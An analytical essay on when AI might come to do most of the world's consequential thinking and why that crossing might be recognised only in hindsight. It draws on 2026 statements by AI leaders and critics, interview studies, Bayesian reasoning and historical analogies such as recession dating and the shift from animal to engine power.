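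His count of two tasks may well be out of date, because he made it before the autumn's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude in November. The point about hiring comes closest to addressing how work is divided between people and AI, but it is weak evidence, because a firm that hires ten people and triples its use of AI could still be handing over a growing share of its thinking. None of the definitions he tries is based on AI doing most of the cognitive work.

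Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", The Week reports.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They chart opinions on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between an ability and its effects. In their view, many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

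Kapoor and colleagues want to take both enthusiasm and scepticism about superintelligence seriously. In their medical example, an enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point but go on to ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make trials faster.

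In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's large economic and social effects to take decades and called superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They also predicted that controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs. In such an economy, AI could do most of the cognitive work while people kept real authority over it.

Slow institutions would delay the crossing on the difference reading, because an analysis adds to AI's share only if it changes something. On the volume reading, AI analyses count even if they wait for years in a regulator's queue, so the crossing could come long before anyone noticed its effects.

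### Where they really disagree

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January | It has begun | Machines smarter than people |
| Altman | February | Possible by the end of 2028 | A majority of intellectual capacity, without calling it the Singularity |
| Musk | March | It has begun | Self-improving AI with unpredictable results |
| Hassabis | May | It lies ahead | Undefined |
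| Altman | July | It has begun | Superintelligence, arriving gradually |
| Marcus | Summer | It has not begun | Mainly machines smarter than people |
| Huang | Summer | It is "made up" | Undefined |
| Clark | October | It has begun | Faster science |
| Kapoor and colleagues | November | Institutions will set the pace | Self-improving AI, as something to test |

Nobody who announced the Singularity in 2026 meant that AI was doing most of the consequential thinking, so the announcements do not contradict KMO, who thought the process had started but the crossing had not happened. Much of the disagreement also arises because speakers mean different things by "Singularity". The gradual change Altman means can be under way even if the superhuman machine Marcus means does not exist, and Marcus calls Hassabis's "foothills" a safer description.

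The remaining disagreement is mostly about the future. TheZvi argues in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what it will be able to do, and the forecasts support this. In February Altman thought early superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Musk expected AI to outdo any human by 2027, while Marcus thinks superintelligence will most likely not come this decade. Kapoor and colleagues are an exception, since they expect rapid progress in AI but disagree with the executives about what society will do with it.

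Williams (2026) finds in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change but not its direction. He is broadly sympathetic to those arguments but thinks none of them is decisive.

Observers also disagree about how much AI is already speeding up its own development. Williams cites a November assessment by METR, which found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Kapoor and colleagues warn that most tests of self-improvement use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended work. They plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, and if the models began to pass, that would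 resolve much of the disagreement.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. The questions covered how AI might come to automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and rules mattered.

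Twenty of the 25 people interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that ideas were easy to produce and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.

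In 25 interviews, researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched objections fail one after another. One academic said that skepticism was part of academic culture, and another participant said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants noted that academics who expect automated research tend to leave for the companies. Most participants said their colleagues thought much as they did, so the interviews probably contain far fewer than 25 independent opinions.

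A bigger problem is that the people who agreed to take part may have been the most worried of the 182 whom Field and colleagues invited. If only 40 per cent of the other 157 shared the majority's concern, it would be held by 45 per cent of everyone invited, compared with 80 per cent of participants. Field and colleagues say that the sample was not random and make no claim about a consensus. One author developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions for the main comparisons, although some participants came from Anthropic.

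The interviews also predate every announcement in the table. Several participants said that a demonstration, such as AI discovering a new algorithm or succeeding in a mathematics competition, would change their minds, and AI produced many mathematical results in 2026. If the study were repeated, participants might have fewer doubts about AI's ability, though not necessarily about explosive growth.

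### How much a statement is worth

A statement is evidence for the crossing only if the speaker would be less likely to make it without one. In the usual formula,

new odds = old odds × P(statement if it has happened) / P(statement if it has not).

An announcement that the crossing has happened would be much stronger evidence from a critic such as Marcus than from an AI executive, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose the chance that it has happened is 10 per cent, and that an executive would announce it with a probability of 90 per cent if it had happened and 60 per cent if it had not. One announcement raises the chance to 14 per cent. Three independent ones would raise it to 27 per cent, but if two of the executives are repeating the third, it stays at 14. Marcus accuses Altman of such repetition, saying that he is "simply aping Elon". If Marcus himself would announce a crossing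 with a probability of 30 per cent if it had happened and 1 per cent if it had not, his announcement alone would raise the chance from 10 to 77 per cent.

Musk's announcements deserve little weight by this test. Electrek (2026) points out that in 2024 he predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. It also notes that he made his latest claims while Tesla's sales were falling for a second year. His January statement coincided with a $20 billion funding round for xAI. Clark has similar interests but is more open about them. He writes that he both narrates what happens in AI and helps cause it.

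Critics have interests too. Marcus has a bet and a reputation as a doubter to defend, and Kapoor and colleagues published their essay to launch a research organisation. Commercial interests also do not reliably predict what someone will say. Huang, who sells the chips that an AI boom requires, called the singularity made up.

Forecasters' past accuracy is a better guide than their motives, and neither side has been consistently more accurate. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. Musk has made the opposite error, predicting AI advances by dates that passed without them.

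Insiders know things that nobody else can. In August, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on its unreleased Astra model. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. A critic who tests only public models may therefore be out of date. Outside assessors can partly close this gap when a company lets them in, as Anthropic did with METR.

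But an unreleased model shows only what AI can do, and the crossing depends on how much of the world's thinking AI actually does. An OpenAI executive can look up how many hours the company's agents worked last week, but knows no more than Marcus does about how a health ministry reached its last decision. This may be why none of the 2026 statements gives a measured figure for AI's share of that thinking. Clark's one measurement from inside Anthropic counts code, Altman's majority is a forecast about capacity, and Musk compares the intelligence of machines and people.

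## Why the crossing might be recognised only afterwards

As long as nobody measures AI's share of the world's thinking, people could pass the crossing without knowing it. KMO expects this, and writes that the crossing "will be long past" by the time anyone realises. He doesn't say why, but people have been slow to recognise other large changes, for several reasons.

### Late and conflicting statistics

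A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, officially dates recessions in the United States. It dates the start of a recession to the month in which economic activity peaked. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008) still gave November 2001, the start of an expansion, as the latest turning point. The economy had already peaked in December 2007, but the committee announced this only a year later, in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008).

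For most of that year, the main measures of the economy disagreed. Payroll employment peaked in December 2007 and fell every month afterwards. But gross domestic product, measured by output, dipped at the end of 2007, rose for two quarters and did not fall again until the third quarter of 2008. Sales by manufacturers and traders did not peak until June 2008. The committee also had to wait until the decline was large enough to count as a recession. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) lists data revisions as another reason for delay.

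A delay of about a year was fairly typical for the committee. The dates in *Official BCDC Announcements*, a list on committee member Jeffrey Frankel's website, imply that it took eight months to announce the peak of March 2001, 20 months for the trough of November 2001 and 15 months for the trough of June 2009. If the crossing were announced 12 months late, AI's share would by then be 82 per cent at 4.6-fold annual growth and 96 per cent at 25-fold. The committee could also rely on a large monthly survey of employers, but no such survey measures how cognitive work is divided between people and AI.

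### Engines and working animals

A recession at least brings a fall that people can feel. When one growing quantity overtakes another, nothing has to fall.

Machines overtook working animals as a source of mechanical power in the United States soon after the Civil War. Animals supplied 63 per cent of the country's installed horsepower in 1860, 51 per cent in 1870 and 44 per cent in 1880, according to the government's *Historical Statistics of the United States*. Steam engines, water wheels, windmills and sails supplied the rest. Interpolating between these figures puts the crossing in about 1872, but nothing unusual happened to either animal or machine power around then. The horsepower of working animals grew by a third during the 1870s, so a horse dealer would have seen the business growing. Factory power also rose steadily, from 114 horsepower per 100 workers in 1869 to 125 in 1879 and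 140 in 1889, according to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

People at the time also lacked the figures. Daugherty's survey of the country's engines and other power equipment, *The Development of Horsepower Equipment in the United States*, came out in a government volume of the 1920s. Some of the volume's statistics had previously appeared only in scattered places or in mimeographed reports, and some had never appeared. Anyone who wanted to date the crossing from such a collection had to wait about half a century.

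The date when machine power overtook animal power is still uncertain. Machine power grew only about 3 per cent a year faster than animal power, so assuming each animal had 20 per cent more horsepower would put the crossing six years later. A 20 per cent error in measuring human work would move the AI crossing by only three weeks if AI work grew 25-fold a year, or six weeks if it grew 4.6-fold.

### The industrial revolution, measured again

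In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head grew by about 1.1 per cent a year from 1780 to 1801 and 1.6 per cent from 1801 to 1831, which fitted the popular idea of a sudden take-off. In the 1980s, some 150 years after the change, the economic historians Nick Crafts and Knick Harley revised these estimates sharply downwards. Crafts's figures for the same two periods were only about 0.35 and 0.5 per cent, which made the change look gradual.

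Much of the revision came from new weights. Cotton production grew extremely fast, but cotton was at first a small part of industry, and older indices gave it too much weight. If cotton grows by 8 per cent a year and all other industry by 1 per cent, industry as a whole grows by 2.75 per cent when cotton has a weight of a quarter, but by 1.7 per cent when it has a weight of a tenth.

An index built in 2026 might give software too much weight, as early indices of British industrial growth did with cotton, because AI use in software is unusually high and unusually well recorded. The index would then date the overall crossing too early. A historian in 2060 could move the date by changing the weights, without discovering anything new about how people and machines worked.

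Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that slow national growth hid radical change in particular industries and regions. Lancashire's cotton mills changed suddenly, even though revised estimates show slow growth nationally. This is a reason to date crossings field by field as well as overall.

### A peak in oil

KMO gave up on the Singularity in 2007 partly because he believed that conventional oil production had peaked. He now writes that the supposed peak, then only about a year old, was too recent to accept with much confidence. Any month of record output looks like a peak until a later month exceeds it, so only years of further data could confirm that output would not exceed its 2005–2006 high.

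A crossing doesn't need later data in quite the same way. If AI does 51 per cent of the work in one year, that remains true even if its share falls to 45 per cent the next. But KMO means a lasting transfer. AI's share could hover around one half for years if growth slowed there. On the value reading, it could also fall back if the price of AI thinking collapsed. A historian would then look for the last crossing, which can be identified only after a long time has passed without another.

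### Consequences that have not happened yet

The philosopher Arthur Danto described a kind of delay that better statistics cannot remove. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), he imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything the moment it happens, including what people think, and writes it down at once. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the next 30 years had not happened yet. Danto called such statements, which describe an event by referring to a later one, "narrative sentences".

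"The Singularity began in 2026" is a narrative sentence, since it can be true only if the rest of the Singularity follows. A statement about AI's share of consequential work can also depend on later events, because of the word "consequential". Suppose that in 2028 an AI system proposes 1,000 drug molecules and a team of chemists proposes ten. If only one molecule ever reaches patients and it came from the chemists, then on the difference reading the AI's proposals contributed almost nothing. Clinical trials might not settle the outcome until 2036, so even complete records from 2028 would not be enough to calculate AI's share for that year.

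The volume reading avoids the problem because it counts all thinking that feeds into research, regardless of its results. A statistician could also use the consequences that experts expected in 2028. AI's share would then be available on time, but it would partly be a forecast that the trials could prove wrong.

### The event horizon

AI leaders often compare the Singularity to a black hole, whose event horizon is the boundary beyond which not even light can escape. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk in February 2025 ("We are on the event horizon of the singularity") and Sam Altman that June ("We are past the event horizon"). By August 2026, according to Axios, the people building frontier AI increasingly believed they had already passed it.

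The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison with a black hole to explain why people might not notice the crossing. He told Business Insider, in remarks quoted by The Week, that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the horizon and is separated from the rest of the universe for ever, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

The comparison with a black hole's event horizon fits in that nothing marks the point of crossing. But an astronaut who knew the black hole's mass and their own position could calculate when they would pass the horizon, despite feeling nothing there. Similarly, people with enough data could calculate AI's share of consequential cognitive work while daily life seemed unchanged. Unlike passing an event horizon, this crossing could be reversed, since AI's share could rise above one half and fall again. The Long Now Foundation explains that the metaphor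 is about what happens if technology keeps accelerating, which is a different question from who does most of the thinking.

Ord recalls that Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole seemed to break down at the horizon, and that physicists took decades to establish that the breakdown was an artefact of his coordinates. This part of the physics fits the crossing better, because the crossing also depends on a choice of measure. If statisticians gave human thinking twice as much weight, the date of the crossing would move later, even though nobody had done anything differently.

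Other definitions might be easier to apply at the time of the crossing. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, argues that recursive self-improvement is a threshold that can in principle be checked, because a system either improves its own successor without human direction or does not. In practice, people may disagree about how much human direction is allowed. Shivam quotes a 2025 essay in which Altman distinguished a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement from a system that updates its own code completely autonomously.

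### How late would people be?

Suppose that everyone agrees on a definition and that someone continuously estimates A / H, the ratio of AI work to human work. The estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three, which here means that their logarithm has a standard deviation σ of ln 3, or about 1.1. With no other information, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that the crossing has passed once the estimated ratio reaches

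e^(1.645σ) = 6.1,

because 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. A ratio of 6.1 corresponds to an AI share of 6.1 / 7.1, or 86 per cent. If the estimate happens to be exactly right, that is also the true share at the time.

The 86 per cent does not depend on how fast AI work grows. Growth determines only how long the ratio takes to rise from 1 to 6.1:

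delay = 1.645σ / ln(a/h) years.

Human work grows by 4 per cent a year in these examples, so h is 1.04. This makes ln(a/h) about 3.18 when AI work grows 25-fold a year and 1.49 when it grows 4.6-fold.

| Typical error in the ratio | AI share at 95% confidence | Delay at 25-fold growth | Delay at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 76% | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| Factor of 3 | 86% | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
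| Factor of 10 | 98% | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |

A typical error of a factor of three may be slightly optimistic. A supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers' work OpenAI's hardware could do if its models were as good as experts. The central estimate is 20 million, which could be too high or too low by about a factor of ten. If that range is a 90 per cent interval, the typical error is a factor of four. The observer then reaches 95 per cent confidence when AI's share is 91 per cent, which is 0.7 years after the crossing at the faster rate and 1.5 years after it at the slower one.

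The delay also depends on whether the observer's estimates happen to be too low or too high. An observer whose estimates are always three times too low becomes confident only when AI's true share is 95 per cent, which at 4.6-fold annual growth is two years after the crossing. One whose estimates are always three times too high becomes confident at 67 per cent, after about six months. Averaging four independent estimates would halve σ and so halve the delay. But averaging would not remove the error in the conversion from tokens to human thought if all four estimates used the same one.

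These delays assume that the data appear immediately. Figures that come out six months late add six months.

However, people would suspect the crossing before it happened. The observer's estimate of the chance that it has happened reaches 5 per cent when AI's share is 14 per cent, and 50 per cent at the crossing. The period of serious doubt therefore lasts 1.1 years at 25-fold growth and 2.4 years at 4.6-fold, with the crossing in the middle. "Long past" fairly describes how far AI's share would have risen by the time people were sure, but it exaggerates how much time would have passed.

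### Dating the crossing as it happens

There is a good argument that people could recognise the crossing sooner. AI systems log nearly everything they do, and companies can count that activity within days, whereas working animals left no record of their hours. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published its agents' running time for mid-August.

Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an even more relevant measurement, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Between March and August, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. The ratio of this work to all other work grew 35-fold in those five months, and at that pace the share would pass one half about six weeks after the August measurement. Two measurements cannot show that the growth was steady, and the share of work done under light supervision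 is not AI's share of all the thinking. But someone who had chosen this measure in March could have followed it towards one half almost month by month.

Human thinking isn't logged, but if human work grows by only about 4 per cent a year, one careful estimate of it remains usable for several years. Nearly all the change in the ratio comes from AI work, which companies record. An error in the estimate of human work shifts the calculated date of the crossing by a fixed amount, and a later study can correct it.

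Somebody has to fix the measure in advance, however, as mathematicians did with their lists of famous problems. Different measures would give crossing dates years apart, so anyone who chooses the measure afterwards can also choose the date. But a measure fixed in 2026 could become outdated, as the old weights for cotton did. Statisticians could publish a prompt figure using the agreed weights and revise it later, as they already do for economic growth.

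The recession of 2007 also offers some support. On 1 May 2008, the economists John Irons and Josh Bivens wrote that the expansion had almost surely ended and that the recession's official start would probably be in the last quarter of 2007 or the first quarter of 2008. Capital's *From the „I told you so” department* (2009) compares their prediction with the committee's announcement, which came seven months later. The committee was slow partly because it wanted to be certain. But people remembered this prediction because it came true, and economists have also announced recessions that never arrived.

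### Detecting an acceleration

An intelligence explosion is harder to detect, because an observer has to find a change in the rate of growth instead of comparing two amounts. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues proposed, among other measures, that AI companies report data to help governments detect the onset of an explosion. The data would include the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms become more efficient. They concede in a note that nobody has yet worked out how to define an explosion precisely.

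A long delay in recognising the crossing would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. One set of central estimates has AI progressing ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after AI research is fully automated. If a committee then took 12 months to announce the change, as long as the NBER took to announce in 2008 that a recession had begun, AI would meanwhile have made a decade of progress at today's pace.

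Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how soon an ideal observer could distinguish an explosion from steady growth. In their model, software improves through separate advances, each of which multiplies its quality by the same factor. Advances arrive at a constant average rate during steady growth, while in an explosion each one raises that rate. The observer sees every advance and knows the original rate and how much each advance would raise it in an explosion. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of advances, with at most a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either kind of growth for the other.

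| Improvement from each advance | Advances needed | Average time to a decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The last column is the time until software quality becomes infinite, where the model stops making sense. The observer does best when progress consists of many small advances. If each advance raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the evidence after n advances grows roughly as ℓ²n³, so when ℓ is small the observer needs about 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3) advances to decide. Making ℓ eight times as large cuts that number only to a quarter, so the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen twice as much by the time the observer can decide.

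Li and colleagues present the months as illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that software quality initially doubles about every four and a half months, and that the loop is as strong as Chan, Winter and colleagues' central estimates imply. A real observer would do worse than the ideal one. An observer who didn't know the original rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many advances. Real observers also see papers and product releases, some of them mistaken, instead of a clean list of advances.

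The test works only because the observer has to choose between two known patterns. Ord shows that without such an assumption, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion that runs towards infinity, because that depends on everything that happens later. If a system's abilities grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, they would still be finite at every future date, though many people would suspect such an explosion after the first three months.

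A curve can fit the past and still fail afterwards. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recall, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to one to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper.

### Evidence that both sides expected

More data might not settle the matter even for experts. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts for a workshop on automating AI research. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, or slower progress that would level off before AI matched people at everything.

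*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that people who expected slow AI progress and people who expected fast progress could each explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other group. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, the slow-progress group saw a lack of general intelligence. The fast-progress group blamed the software around the models, which they thought somebody would soon improve. When AI took over more research tasks, the fast-progress group expected this to speed up the automation of the rest. The slow-progress group replied that the automated tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and check, so AI would simply reach the hard ones sooner.

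Both views predict such evidence, so it barely favours either. Evidence that would distinguish them may come late. Toner and colleagues describe tests of AI's abilities as leading indicators, because a system can do a task before anyone relies on it, and records of how companies use AI as trailing indicators. But they knew of no tests for generating research ideas or setting a research strategy, and they warned that there might be little evidence of progress on the most advanced tasks until shortly before full automation. Tests of research judgement such as TasteVal have since begun to fill the gap. Employment figures could take even longer to change, because a company might sideline its researchers long before it dismissed any.

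Toner and colleagues also think AI research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. Insiders would then see the change as it happened, while everyone else would learn of it afterwards. Even open research can take months to be published. CSET published the findings of its July workshop only the following January.

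The dispute at the workshop, however, was mainly about the future. The two groups could agree that AI had done 60 per cent of a company's research this year and still disagree about next year. To measure AI's share, they would need an up-to-date list of the work, because in one scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, people keep discovering new kinds of research that AI cannot yet do. A count based on an old list would leave out the work that people had moved to.

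### Waiting for the economy

Someone who distrusts companies and experts could look for the change in national statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes several tests for a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply because computers can replace other inputs. If they can, spending on information technology should take a growing share of the economy as the technology gets cheaper, capital should earn a growing share of national income and wages a shrinking one, and productivity growth should speed up.

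Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative for the United States. Some trends, including capital's share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but he calculated that at that pace they would take about a century to reach the level he associated with a singularity. He reached the same overall conclusion in the version he published in 2021. His data predate the wide use of language models, so they are not evidence about 2026.

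The tests are still useful because AI companies do not control the figures, but they would probably detect the crossing late. Governments revise economic statistics, as the committee found in 2008, and AI has to change how firms work before it changes output. Similarly, Axios says an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies must redesign their work and governments must develop expertise. If AI thinking became abundant and nearly free, capital's share of income might hardly rise, even if AI did most of the work.

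In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can meaningfully identify artificial general intelligence (AGI) only in retrospect. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what human minds can. People care about it because of its expected effects but have to define it by what a system can do, and the two are only loosely connected. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects depend on how people adapt products and institutions to AI over many years, so businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently if a company declared it had built AGI. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, where a single test showed that the bomb existed and what it could do.

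The crossing avoids part of this criticism because it depends on the work AI has done and doesn't require any single system to meet a definition. Reaching one half could still trigger a rule, such as one requiring a company to admit outside auditors once AI does half of its research. For such a rule, a prompt measurement matters more than an exact one. If the auditors arrived when AI's true share was 35 or 65 per cent, they would be early or late by only two months at 25-fold growth and five months at 4.6-fold.
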